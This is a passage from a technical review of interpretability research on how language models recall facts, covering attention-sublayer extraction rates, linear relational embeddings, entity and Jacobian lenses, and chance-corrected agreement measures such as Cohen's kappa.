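A match between an update and the output is partly built into the extraction test. Layers only add to the residual stream, so the model's final scores are, apart from normalisation, a sum that includes a contribution from every update at the final position. The test compares the top token of one contribution with the top token of the whole sum.

Suppose, for example, that a model has to choose between two tokens, and each update favours one of them at random. Two unrelated updates would agree half the time. If the total consists of two equally strong updates, each agrees with the total 75 percent of the time. With 96 equally strong updates, the number in GPT-2's 48 layers, this falls to 53 percent. But if one of the 96 is as strong as the other 95 combined, it agrees with the total 75 percent of the time. The built-in agreement is therefore small for an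 ordinary update and large for a dominant one. The percentages would be different with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, but a dominant update would still match more often than a weak one for the same reason.

An extraction event still reflects a direct contribution to the answer, because an update whose top token is "trumpet" raises the score of "trumpet" relative to every other token. In this respect, the extraction rate is closer to the model's computation than a readout of the subject state is. The match does not show how the update came to favour "trumpet".

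An MLP, for example, may only repeat what attention wrote earlier, since its input is the running total at the same position. Geva and colleagues report that attention matched before the MLP in 17.4 percent of cases and never matched in another 10.2 percent. It is unclear from their wording whether these are percentages of all prompts. If they are, more than half of the MLPs' 31.3 percent extraction rate comes from prompts where attention had already matched.

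*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how Llama-3.2-3B recalls the same facts in six languages, avoids counting such repeats. It redefines the extraction event as the first layer at which an update's top token matches. If attention matches at layers 15 and 18 and an MLP matches at layer 20, the original definition gives three events and the new one gives only the event at layer 15.

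The correction is weaker in practice because Lu and colleagues run the analysis separately for attention and for MLPs. In the example, the MLP's match at layer 20 would still count as the first MLP match, even though attention had produced the answer five layers earlier. Excluding that match would require a single search across both kinds of sublayer. The correction also leaves the any-layer rate unchanged for both kinds, since any prompt with a match has a first match. It changes only the layer at which extraction seems to happen. For English prompts, the corrected analysis points to the attention sublayer at layer 15, which produces the correct English answer less often when the prompt is in another language.

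The same paper also uses the name "answer extraction rate" for a different score, which applies the logit lens to the whole state at the final position and peaks around layer 21. This later peak is consistent with the earlier one, because an update can favour the answer several layers before the answer becomes the top prediction from the whole state.

### Several heads can add up to one answer

On the three-step account, an extraction event is a kind of lookup. The final position uses the relation it holds to query the subject state and gets back the one attribute that fits. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, argue that much of recall works differently. They studied 106 prompts covering ten relations in Pythia-2.8b, and split each attention head's effect on the output into the part that comes from the subject's tokens and the part from the relation's tokens.

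For "The Colosseum is in the country of", they find heads that read mainly the subject and promote words such as "Italy" and "Rome". These heads do much the same whatever the question is. For example, one still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. Other heads read mainly the relation and promote countries in general, without promoting Italy over the others. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs at the final position mostly behave like the relation heads. The model outputs "Italy" because both groups promote it.

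One mixed head shows how the addition works. When the prompt asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the part of the head's output that comes from the relation gives "games" a score of 1.08 and "basketball" 1.03. The part that comes from his name gives "basketball" 0.40, more than any other token. The two parts add up to 1.43 for "basketball" and 1.35 for "games", so the correct answer ranks first even though neither the general preference for sports nor the association with Jordan required a lookup of his sport.

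All four kinds of component contribute substantially to the correct answer's score. Across the dataset, subject heads supply 18 percent of it, relation heads 24 percent, mixed heads 27 percent and MLPs 30 percent, after Chughtai and colleagues set aside several components that suppress it. Some individual heads rank the correct answer first on their own, but Chughtai and colleagues claim that each mechanism may be insufficient alone and that the sum is more reliable.

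This matters for the extraction rate because Geva and colleagues project the output of a whole attention sublayer, which is the sum of all its heads. If one head promotes facts about the Colosseum and another promotes countries, the sublayer's top token can be "Italy" even if no head ranks it first. The knockout results do not show whether this happens, because blocking the relation's tokens would lower the extraction rate whether they supplied a query or part of the sum.

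Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *InversionView*, with evidence from GPT-2 XL, the version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues used. Their method trains a second model to generate other inputs that would produce nearly the same output from a given attention head. The output encodes whatever those inputs have in common. They inspected 25 heads in the upper half of the network that often contribute to factual answers. The heads that carry information about the subject tended to carry its best-known attribute, regardless of the relation in the prompt. In one case, a head's output encoded "soccer" on a prompt about sport, but an input about the person's language produced nearly the same output. They found no reliable sign that the relation determines which attribute a head retrieves. They also warn against strong conclusions, because heads they did not inspect may work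 by lookup.

There is some evidence that such heads exist. Chughtai and colleagues found a handful whose attention to the subject depends on the relation, all of them concerned with countries. They also found that the roles of heads are less distinct in a larger model, Pythia-6.9b. One of its relation heads promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation's tokens. When they blocked those tokens from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same sports regardless of the subject. In that model, then, the relation's tokens carry information about the subject. If the same happens in GPT-2, some of the 30.2 percent of prompts that kept an extraction event with the subject blocked may still have depended on the subject.

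### Extraction events without a fact to recall

The name "extraction" suggests that the model retrieved a fact it knew. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) test this in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* by applying the measure to predictions that a model reaches in other ways. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it learned where she was born, or because her name sounds Swedish. The answer is correct either way, so keeping only correct answers does not separate the two cases.

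They built four sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL and for two Llama 2 models:

- **Exact recall.** The subject is fairly well known (over 1,000 Wikipedia page views in 2019), and the prediction is correct. It also has to appear among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the prompt, and filters must find no shortcut that would explain it.
- **Heuristics.** The subject is an invented name. The model's prediction is stable across rewordings, and the filters identify one shortcut. For example, GPT-2 XL makes "Hirashima Hideyoshi" a citizen of Japan because of the name, and "Balo Windhair" a citizen of Canada because the wording of the prompt favours that answer.
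- **Guesswork.** The subject is real but obscure, and the prediction appears for only one rewording.
- **Generic text.** The prompt is the start of an ordinary Wikipedia sentence, and the next word is something like "the" or "other".

Saynova and colleagues plot the extraction rate layer by layer for GPT-2 XL without listing the values, but the differences are large. Guesses have much lower rates than exact recall. The guessed word does appear under a looser test that looks below first place in an update's ranking, so the updates seem to promote it too weakly to rank it first. The rates for exact recall are higher than those on CounterFact. So far, the results fit the idea that an extraction event marks a retrieved fact.

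The heuristics set is an exception. Its curves need an axis that runs to 0.9, while 0.35 is enough for each of the other three sets. The subjects in this set do not exist, so the model cannot have learned facts about them, yet the updates match the prediction more often than they do for facts it has probably memorised. Saynova and colleagues attribute these predictions to the MLPs at the final position. Late MLPs also match often on generic text, where the prediction may be a word like "and" and there is no attribute to extract. A match with an MLP update is therefore poor evidence of recall. Consistent with this, Chughtai and colleagues found that MLPs promote much the same sports for every athlete, and an MLP that always promotes "football" will match on every footballer.

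Attention can rely on shortcuts as well. Geva and colleagues examined the weights of individual heads. For 30.2 percent of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, they found that the answer was among the ten tokens some head associates most strongly with one of the subject's tokens. They describe these associations as stored knowledge. Some do look like facts, such as the link from "iPod" to "Apple", but others look more like guesses from a name. For the theologian Philippus van Limborch, a head links "van" to "Amsterdam". Heads that produce the answer for many prompts also link "Sven" to "Swedish" and "Hiro" to "Japanese".

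How much this affects the original result depends on how many CounterFact prompts can be completed by a shortcut. Of the 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, Saynova and colleagues flagged 510 as possibly relying on heuristics, mostly because the wording alone suggests the answer, as "professionally plays the sport of ice" suggests "hockey". Another 365, some of them also among the 510, concern subjects too obscure for the model to have been likely to memorise. That leaves about 478 candidates for exact recall. An extraction rate of 68.2 percent corresponds to about 825 prompts, so at least 347 of these, or 42 percent, would fall outside the 478 candidates even if every candidate had an extraction event. The filters show only that a shortcut was available, and the model may have known many of these facts anyway. Some of the 478 may also be lucky guesses, which cannot be detected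 in CounterFact because it has only one wording per fact.

Knockout separates the four sets better than the extraction rate does. When Saynova and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to the subject, the prediction's probability fell by up to 80 percent for exact recall, 40 percent for guesses and 7 percent for generic text. For the invented names, it hardly fell, and where the prompt's wording had suggested the answer, blocking the subject made that answer more likely.

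## How well do linear readouts reproduce the model's answers?

GPT-J runs almost 20 more layers of attention and MLPs to get from the subject state for Miles Davis to the answer "trumpet". A linear readout replaces all of these layers with one matrix multiplication, sometimes plus a constant. This reproduces nearly all of the model's answers for some kinds of fact and almost none for others. The best-studied linear readout is the linear relational embedding (LRE), and researchers have tried to explain in several recent papers why its agreement with the model varies so much.

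### Building an LRE from derivatives

Let $F(s)$ be the output state that the model computes at the end of "Miles Davis plays the" when the subject state is $s$. Hernandez and colleagues take an example subject with state $s_0$, such as the tuba player Carol Jantsch, and approximate $F$ by a first-order Taylor expansion around it:

$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + J_0\,(s - s_0)$$

The Jacobian $J_0$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$ at $s_0$. Each entry is the rate at which one component of the output state changes with one component of the subject state. The prediction for Miles Davis is therefore the output state for Carol Jantsch, plus the change that the derivatives imply for the difference between the two musicians. Collecting the terms gives a matrix times $s$, plus a constant:

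$$F(s) \approx J_0\,s + \bigl(F(s_0) - J_0\,s_0\bigr)$$

An approximation around one musician may not suit another, so Hernandez and colleagues average the matrix and the constant over eight examples:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\bigl(F(s_i) - J_i\,s_i\bigr)$$

When they compute the derivatives for one example, they place the other seven before it as completed facts, so that the model is more likely to answer with an instrument. The finished LRE has one more ingredient, a scaling factor $\beta$:

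$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

The constant $b$ is the anchor, which is the same for every subject. The readout is the top token that the model's final output step produces from $\mathrm{LRE}(s)$.

They added $\beta$ because $W$ underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another. The true change was about 2.5 times the predicted one for athletes' sports and 4.2 times for countries' capitals. They attribute the underestimate to layer normalisation, which discards the scale of its input. For GPT-J they set $\beta$ to 2.25 for every relation, which raised average LRE faithfulness from 0.43 (at $\beta = 1$) to 0.59.

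The value of $\beta$ can change the answer. Suppose the anchor gives "guitar" a score of 2.0 and "trumpet" 1.5, and the subject term $Ws$ for Miles Davis adds 0.4 to "trumpet" and nothing to "guitar". With $\beta = 1$, "guitar" ranks first by 2.0 to 1.9. Raising $\beta$ to 2.25 increases the score for "trumpet" to 2.4, which puts it first.

Rohweder and colleagues apply $\beta$ inside the anchor as well, which gives a slightly different map:

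$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\bigl[F(s_i) + \beta J_i\,(s - s_i)\bigr]$$

This version starts from the average output state of the eight examples and amplifies only the correction for how the new subject differs from them.

### Results for GPT-J and OLMo

Hernandez and colleagues tested LREs on 47 relations in GPT-J and measured faithfulness, which is how often the LRE's top prediction matches the model's answer. Faithfulness exceeded 60 percent for almost half of the relations. Some of the highest scores were for grammar, including 98 percent for the comparative form of an adjective and 95 percent for the past tense of a verb. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia (2025) reports about 90 percent faithfulness on relations between word forms, with similar findings across several languages and models.

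At the low end, no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched GPT-J's answers more than 6 percent of the time for companies' chief executives, although GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies. They conclude that the model decodes such facts non-linearly, perhaps because there are too many possible names to encode linearly at a single layer.

They also compared the LRE with simpler linear readouts:

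- the logit lens, which uses the subject state unchanged
- a translation, which adds the average difference between output state and subject state
- a linear regression from subject states to output states, fitted to eight examples
- an LRE applied to the name's initial embedding, before any layer has run

All four agreed with the model less often than the LRE did. The translation's low score indicates that the matrix $W$ is needed, and the embedding's low score indicates that the early layers add something the LRE depends on. The regression is a weak comparison, however, because eight examples are far too few to determine its matrix. GPT-J's states have 4,096 components, so the matrix has nearly 17 million entries.

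For the same reason, a failed LRE is limited evidence that a relation is non-linear. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, 2026) trained linear probes on many more facts per relation, with the answer's output embedding as the target. At the best layer, the mean reciprocal rank averaged 0.69 for facts about people and 0.58 for facts about companies. This shows that a linear map can exist even when the LRE's eight derivatives fail to reveal it, though not that chief executives are linearly decodable, because each category pools several relations.

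A second worry is that the worked examples reveal the relation before the model reaches the subject's name. Hernandez and colleagues applied their LREs to states from prompts that contained only the name, and got similar results. For most relations, then, the LRE works without a hint about the question in the state.

Rohweder and colleagues repeated the measurement on OLMo-3-7B and found the same wide spread. LRE faithfulness was 87.5 percent for countries' capitals and 7.5 percent for people's fathers.

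| Relation | GPT-J (2023) | OLMo-3-7B (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Landmark's continent | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| City's country | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Landmark's country | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Country's currency | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Company's headquarters | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Person's father | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Company's chief executive | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The two columns differ in more than the model. Only the OLMo scores include facts that the model gets wrong, and Rohweder and colleagues tuned each LRE on the subjects they scored. Those subjects also include the eight in the worked examples and the eight used to estimate the map. This overlap matters little for the father relation, which has over 900 people, but the capitals relation has only 24 countries, so only eight of them were in neither group.

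A third figure for GPT-J shows how much the target matters. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) follows the same derivative-based procedure and reports an average "faithfulness" of 0.41 over the 47 relations, against 0.59 in the original LRE paper. But it defines faithfulness as accuracy against the gold object, while the original paper measured agreement with the model's own output.

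### Effects of model, layer and wording

Agreement also depends on the layer. When predicting athletes' sports, the LRE worked on GPT-J's states from layer 7 to layer 17, and then its score fell sharply. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the later layers replace information about the subject with information about the next word, which in this prompt is "plays". When they removed the words that express the relation, so that the sport came directly after the name, the score kept improving in later layers.

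Rewording the prompt had little effect on the LRE in GPT-J. Four ways of asking for a capital gave scores between 0.84 and 0.87, and three ways of asking for an occupation gave 0.41 to 0.46.

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) studied the same three factors with a different readout and with whole sentences as subjects. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B what language a sentence is in, what tense it uses, whether it is true, and whether it states a fact or an opinion. For each question, they trained a linear probe on the model's state for the sentence, without the question in the prompt, to match the model's own distribution over the allowed answers. The loss was the KL divergence between the probe's distribution and the model's.

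The measure of agreement is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect match. In the middle layer of Llama, the probe scored 0.98 against the model's answers for language, 0.95 for tense, 0.94 for truth and 0.88 for fact or opinion. The last result is informative because Llama is bad at this task. Its answers scored 0.63 against the correct labels, slightly below the score for always giving the more common label. The probe also scored 0.63 against the correct labels, so it reproduced many of the model's mistakes.

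These scores are not comparable with LRE faithfulness. The probe was trained on thousands of sentences and chose from 2 to 20 possible answers, whereas an LRE is fitted on eight examples and chooses from the whole vocabulary. When Valer and colleagues shuffled the states across sentences, the probe still scored 0.49 for truth and 0.36 for tense, but only 0.05 for language, which has 20 possible answers.

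Scores differed widely between models and layers. The probe's middle-layer score for language was 0.98 in Llama but 0.62 in Gemma. Language and tense were already readable in early layers, while the score for truth peaked in the middle layers. The wording of the question usually mattered less. Asking the language question in Italian instead of English lowered the middle-layer score from 0.98 to 0.90 in Llama and from 0.62 to 0.51 in Gemma. Replacing "True" and "False" with "Yes" and "No" changed the middle-layer score for truth by at most 0.02 in either model.

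Valer and colleagues also adapted the LRE to these questions. It came close to the trained probe only for truth, and its results depended strongly on settings such as $\beta$. In two other cases, its apparent success at predicting the model's answers reflected a strong bias toward particular tokens, such as "Arabic" and "Swahili" for Gemma.

### Readouts that leave out the relation

An LRE for instruments needs a prompt about instruments. The Jacobian lens keeps the idea of averaging derivatives but drops the relation. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues average the derivatives of final states with respect to intermediate states over 1,000 passages of general text:

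$$\bar{J}_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{L}}{\partial h_{t}^{\ell}}\right] \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\bar{J}_\ell\,h)\bigr)$$

Here $t$ is the position of the state and $t'$ is the same position or any later one. An LRE uses only the derivative of the state at the position where the answer appears. The Jacobian lens averages over all positions $t'$, so its top tokens are words that the state tends to make more likely at some point, in text about any subject. The Jacobian lens has no anchor, and it would be the logit lens if $\bar{J}_\ell$ were the identity matrix.

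The entity lens of Rohweder and colleagues lies between the two. It takes its derivatives from a neutral prompt, "Miles Davis is known for", and averages them over reference entities of the same type, such as other people. The simpler of its two versions multiplies the state $s_e$ of entity $e$ by the average derivative:

$$\mathrm{NEL}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i\,s_e$$

The contrastive version first subtracts the state of each reference entity:

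$$\mathrm{CEL}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i\,(s_e - s_i)$$

This is the correction term from their form of the LRE, computed under the neutral prompt and without the average output state that precedes it. Neither version needs $\beta$, because without an anchor $\beta$ would only rescale the result, and the final normalisation removes the scale.

The subtraction should highlight what is distinctive about an entity. For Russia, it should favour "vodka" and "Kremlin" over "Europe", which Russia shares with Spain and Italy. But it can also push the correct answer down the ranking when the reference entities share that answer. For 61 French-speaking people, the median rank of "French" in the contrastive lens was 47 when none of the eight reference people were French and 665 when all eight were French. In the noncontrastive version, the median ranks were 64 and 55, respectively.

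### Predicting the success of an LRE

Rohweder and colleagues tested whether the entity lens could predict which relations have high LRE faithfulness. For each of 28 relations in OLMo, they used layer 17 and took the median log rank of the model's answer in the lens's list. The typical answer ranked about 7th for capitals, 17th for athletes' sports and 5,000th for fathers.

Across the 28 relations, the contrastive lens's score had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.74 with LRE faithfulness, where 1 would mean that the two scores put the relations in the same order. Eleven of the relations concern people, but the correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when each type of subject was left out in turn. It also did not depend on how common the answer tokens are in general.

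With so few relations, though, one or two can change the correlation substantially. It would have been 0.42 if Rohweder and colleagues had not corrected the LRE scores for presidents' birth and election years.

The table gives the same correlation for seven models. It also includes two scores that use the logit lens, one based on the rank of the model's answer and the other on the attributes rate.

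| Model | Contrastive entity lens | Noncontrastive entity lens | Logit lens | Attributes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 | −0.40 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 | −0.10 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 | −0.22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 | −0.01 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 | 0.00 |

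The entity lens has a positive correlation in every model, so the OLMo result is unlikely to be a fluke. Its advantage over the logit lens is less consistent, since the logit lens does better in GPT-J and Qwen3 8B and about equally well in Mistral.

The result also depends on the neutral prompt. In Qwen3 8B, "{} is known for" at first gave a correlation of only 0.34. Rohweder and colleagues noticed that subject states at the start of a prompt had unusually large norms, so they put a line break before the subject, which raised the correlation to 0.66. They made the same change for three other models in the table. Over eight versions of the prompt, the correlation in Qwen3 8B ranged from 0.24 to 0.73. They had a technical reason for the line break, but they added it after seeing a low correlation, so the figures for those four models are weaker evidence than the one for OLMo.

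### Do the measures agree with one another?

Relations with a high attributes rate do not tend to have a high LRE faithfulness, which suggests that the scores in this literature do not all measure the same thing. The correlations between the two, in the last column of the table, range from about −0.55 to 0. With 28 relations, a correlation must be about 0.37 in size to differ significantly from zero at the 5 percent level. Only the correlations for OLMo and Gemma do, and both are negative.

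The attributes rate does not depend on the question, so it is the same for two relations with the same subjects. Capitals and currencies concern largely the same countries, yet OLMo's LRE faithfulness is 0.88 for one and 0.40 for the other. A high attributes rate is therefore no reason to expect that a linear readout will reproduce the model's answers. The entity lens also gives one ranking per subject, but its score can differ between relations because it comes from looking up a different word for each.

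Some measures do agree with each other. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear map by regression on three quarters of the facts in a relation. On the remaining quarter, they measured how much the map increased the cosine similarity between the subject's state and the gold object's state. Across 28 relations, this score correlated with first-token LRE faithfulness at 0.86 to 0.90 in each of four models. The two scores differ in their target and in how the map is fitted, but both test a linear map for one relation.

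The ranking of readouts can also reverse depending on what they are tested on. Gurnee and colleagues compared how well the Jacobian lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens matched the model's next-token prediction. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as its training would suggest, and the Jacobian lens was worst. They then used six sets of prompts that require the model to work out an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as Mars in a question about the colour of a planet. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets and the tuned lens did worst. A researcher who chose a lens by its agreement with the output would therefore pick the one that was worst at identifying these intermediate concepts.

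### Is it the relation or the subject?

There are two main explanations for why LRE faithfulness varies. Hernandez and colleagues interpret their results as meaning that some relations are more linear than others. On this view, the model computes an athlete's sport almost linearly, but computes a company's chief executive in some more complicated way. Rohweder and colleagues favour the explanation that the variation comes from the subject states. If the state for an athlete already makes the sport prominent, a linear map can easily make it the top answer. The state for a company does little to suggest its chief executive, so a linear map has little to amplify.

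The correlation of 0.74 supports the second explanation, since the entity lens ranks words without using the relation. The relation affects the score only by determining which word to look up in that ranking. The result shows that one fixed ranking per subject predicts which of the subject's attributes an LRE will recover, but not that the relation is irrelevant.

To check that the lens reflects prominence, Rohweder and colleagues had the model write freely about each subject and recorded how often it mentioned the gold object. The model mentioned the country for 96 percent of cities and the father for 11 percent of people. Across the 14 relations they tested, this mention rate had a correlation of 0.57 with how often the lens put the gold object in its top five. Calculated from their published figures, the rank correlation between mention rate and LRE faithfulness is about 0.70 across the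 same relations.

Prominence doesn't always predict LRE faithfulness. A country's largest city comes up in free writing about as often as its currency (21 and 20 percent), but faithfulness is 0.92 for the first and 0.40 for the second. Grammar is harder to explain by prominence, because LREs do very well on verbs even though nobody would describe the word "close" as known for its past tense. Rohweder and colleagues left such relations out because the neutral prompt makes no sense for them. Prominence may therefore explain linear decoding of facts about entities but not linear decoding in general.

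Tests with invented subjects provide some evidence for the first explanation. Lu, Liu and colleagues asked four models about invented subjects, such as the star Bolo-03459, and counted how often the models gave an answer instead of declining. The models answered more often for relations with a high linearity score, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84 over 15 relations. The state for an invented star cannot contain a stored fact about its constellation, so something about the relation seems to make a plausible answer easy to produce.

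Christ and colleagues' results fit neither explanation neatly. They trained a linear decoder for each relation and then applied it to the subjects of every other relation. Several decoders scored above 0.7 on a relation they were not trained for. For example, decoders for the gender associated with an occupation and with a university degree partly worked on each other's subjects. The decoders seem to extract broad properties such as gender or country, which many subject states may encode similarly. Other factors also correlate with the variation, including the number of possible answers and how often subject and object occur together in the training data.

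Individual facts provide a stricter test. If prominence makes an LRE work, then within a single relation the LRE should do better on subjects whose answers rank high in the entity lens. Rohweder and colleagues computed this correlation separately for each relation and found a median of only 0.235, with values ranging from −0.40 to 0.66. The lens therefore predicts which relations an LRE will decode well much better than it predicts which subjects the LRE will get right.

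The low correlations may be partly statistical. When an LRE gets nearly every subject right, the answer's rank hardly varies, so there is little to predict. This could apply to musicians' instruments, where LRE faithfulness is 0.89 and the fact-level correlation is about zero. Rohweder and colleagues instead attribute the low correlations to the data. The lowest is for universities, where the scored token is often just "University". In other cases, the name leads the model to a different entity. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens's top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", apparently because of the rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star rho01 Cnc, they included "machining" and "CNC", the abbreviation for computer-controlled machine tools.

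Mistaken identity should affect the LRE too, since it also starts from the state at the last token of the name. But its prompt contains eight worked examples from the same relation, which may help the model interpret the name as the actor or the star. The two readouts would then describe different entities under the same name, and a low correlation between them would be weak evidence about whether prominence matters.

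## How much agreement arises without information about the subject?

A readout that always returned "University" would agree with OLMo-3-7B about where someone studied for 54 of 91 people, or 59 percent. The LRE that Rohweder and colleagues fitted to this relation matches that rate, with an LRE faithfulness of 0.59.

The LRE's individual answers were not published, so the equality could be a coincidence. The LRE may have returned "University" for all 91 people, or it may have missed some of the 54 and matched the model on more distinctive names for some of the others. It would have used information about the person only in the second case.

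A default answer is a token, such as "University", that the model or the readout gives for many subjects regardless of which one the question is about. Several studies give an idea of how much agreement default answers can produce.

### The score of a constant readout

Setting any LRE's scaling factor $\beta$ to 0 turns it into a constant readout. This removes the subject's state from the calculation and leaves only the anchor, which gives the same token for every subject. When Hernandez and colleagues did this in GPT-J, average LRE faithfulness over the 47 relations fell from 0.59 to 0.17.

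Another constant can score higher than the anchor, because the anchor's top token need not be the model's most common answer. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu and colleagues warn that repeated default tokens can inflate LRE faithfulness. They test a stronger baseline that gives every held-out subject the model's most common answer among the training subjects for that relation. This baseline scored about 0.20 on average in each of their four models, while the linear maps they fitted by regression scored 0.53 to 0.56. A constant could therefore account for a little over a third of the maps' score on average.

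The share of agreement that arises without information about the subject differs greatly between relations. Christ and colleagues trained linear decoders for 79 relations and scored them against the gold object on held-out subjects. The decoders averaged 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always guessing the most common object, which uses no information about the subject. They beat this constant guess in 49 relations, tied with it in eight, and did worse in 22.

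The relation between landmarks and their continents is an extreme case. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, left it out because 74 percent of the answers are Antarctica. OLMo's LRE faithfulness of 0.92 is well above that, but GPT-J's is only 0.56. The GPT-J score covers only the landmarks that the model placed correctly, about 798 of 947. Even if all the landmarks it misplaced were in Antarctica, Antarctica would still be the answer for about 69 percent of those 798. A readout that always returned "Antarctica" would therefore have beaten GPT-J's LRE by at least about 13 points.

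Hernandez and colleagues compared each LRE with a random guess and reported that the LRE was consistently better. But when some answers are much more frequent than others, a random guess is easier to beat than always giving the most common answer.

### The number of possible answers

Rohweder and colleagues found that LRE faithfulness most exceeded their entity lens's predictions for the gender of a name (by 29 percentage points), a person's university (26) and a landmark's continent (24). It fell furthest below the predictions for a person's father (38 points) and mother (30), and a company's chief executive (26).

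They attribute this to the number of possible answers. A name is not chiefly known for its gender, so the lens ranks the gender low, but an LRE has only two possible answers. The father relation has hundreds of possible answers, and almost every person has a different one. Across relations, the gap between actual and predicted faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the average number of subjects per answer.

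An LRE can do better than predicted and still do poorly. The LRE's score for the gender of a name is 0.53, or 10 of 19 names. If the model gives only two different answers, the more common one must cover at least 10 names, so a readout that always gives that answer would do at least as well as the LRE.

The university relation fits the explanation only if one counts first tokens instead of full names. The standard scoring rule compares only the first token, and 29 of the 69 different university names listed for the 91 people begin with "University". By the number of gold objects, the relation looks more like fathers than like gender.

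Other relations have the same problem. GPT-J's tokenizer gives the 968 different fathers in the dataset only 400 different first tokens, and the 962 mothers only 380. If the model's answer and the readout's answer are different men named John, the comparison counts them as a match. With LLaMA-13B, every president's year of birth begins with the token "1", so Hernandez and colleagues left that relation out for that model. But in 26 of the 47 relations, every object has a unique first token in all three models they tested.

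First tokens can make a decoder for one relation appear to work on another. When Christ and colleagues applied a decoder for a word's first letter to adjectives, it predicted their superlatives well. They think this is because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

Default answers may also partly explain why models tend to invent answers about made-up subjects when a relation is more linear. Relations with a few common answers may be both easier to fit with a linear map and easier to guess. Lu and colleagues controlled for the variety of gold objects in six ways, and linearity remained a significant predictor of invented answers in five of them. It was not significant (p = 0.09) when they controlled for the effective number of objects, a count that gives rare objects less weight.

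### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa is a standard way to correct a match rate for the answers that two sources would share by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} \qquad p_e = \sum_v P(v)\,Q(v)$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, $P(v)$ is the share of subjects for which the model answers $v$, and $Q(v)$ is the share for which the readout gives $v$. The sum $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the model and the readout gave answers independently at these rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

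Suppose that a model and a readout each answer A for 80 of 100 subjects and B for the other 20, as follows:

| | Readout gives A | Readout gives B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives A | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| Model gives B | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The readout and the output agree on 74 of 100 subjects. Each gives A for 80 subjects and B for 20, so the agreement expected by chance is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, and kappa is $(0.74 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) \approx 0.19$. The readout does only a little better than one that assigns A and B at random in the same proportions. A readout that always gave A would agree with the output on 80 subjects, but its kappa would be 0.

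Lu and colleagues checked an automatic judge against human labels and found 83.3 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.75, which implies chance agreement of only about 33 percent. Raw agreement is 9 percentage points higher than in the example above, but kappa is four times as large.

The published score of 0.59 is compatible with different values of kappa for the university LRE, depending on how often the LRE returned "University". If it did so for everyone, kappa is 0. If it did so for 54 people, as the model did, and chance matches on other tokens are negligible, kappa is about 0.37.

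Kappa has some limitations for readouts that can return any token in the vocabulary:

- It removes only the agreement that a readout could get while ignoring the subject entirely. A readout that recognises baseball players and returns "pitcher" for all of them would get credit for its matches, although it does not distinguish one player's position from another's.
- It becomes unstable when one answer dominates. Suppose the model and the readout each give A for 95 of 100 subjects and B for five. If they choose the same five for B, kappa is 1. If they choose a different five, they still agree on 90 subjects, but kappa is about −0.05. If both always give A, kappa is undefined.
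- It needs a single answer from each side, so it does not apply to top-5 agreement, log ranks or a search for the answer in generated text.

Shuffling avoids the last limitation. A researcher can randomly assign each subject's readout to another subject, score the result as usual, and repeat this many times. For top-1 agreement, the average over all possible shuffles is exactly $p_e$, and the procedure also works for the other scores. Shuffling only among similar subjects makes the baseline stricter. If a researcher shuffles baseball players' readouts only among baseball players, a readout that gives "pitcher" for all of them no longer beats the baseline.

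Valer and colleagues propose a score that can give a warning before anyone fits a readout. If a model gives the same probabilities for every subject, a linear readout can reproduce them with all its weights at zero, so a perfect fit is trivial. Their collapse on the simplex score is

$$\mathrm{CSS} = 1 - H(\bar{p}) + \overline{H(p_s)}$$

where $H$ is entropy scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $\bar{p}$ is the model's average distribution over the allowed answers, and the last term is the average entropy for individual subjects. The score is 1 if the distribution never changes, and 0 if the model is certain about each subject and uses all the answers equally often.

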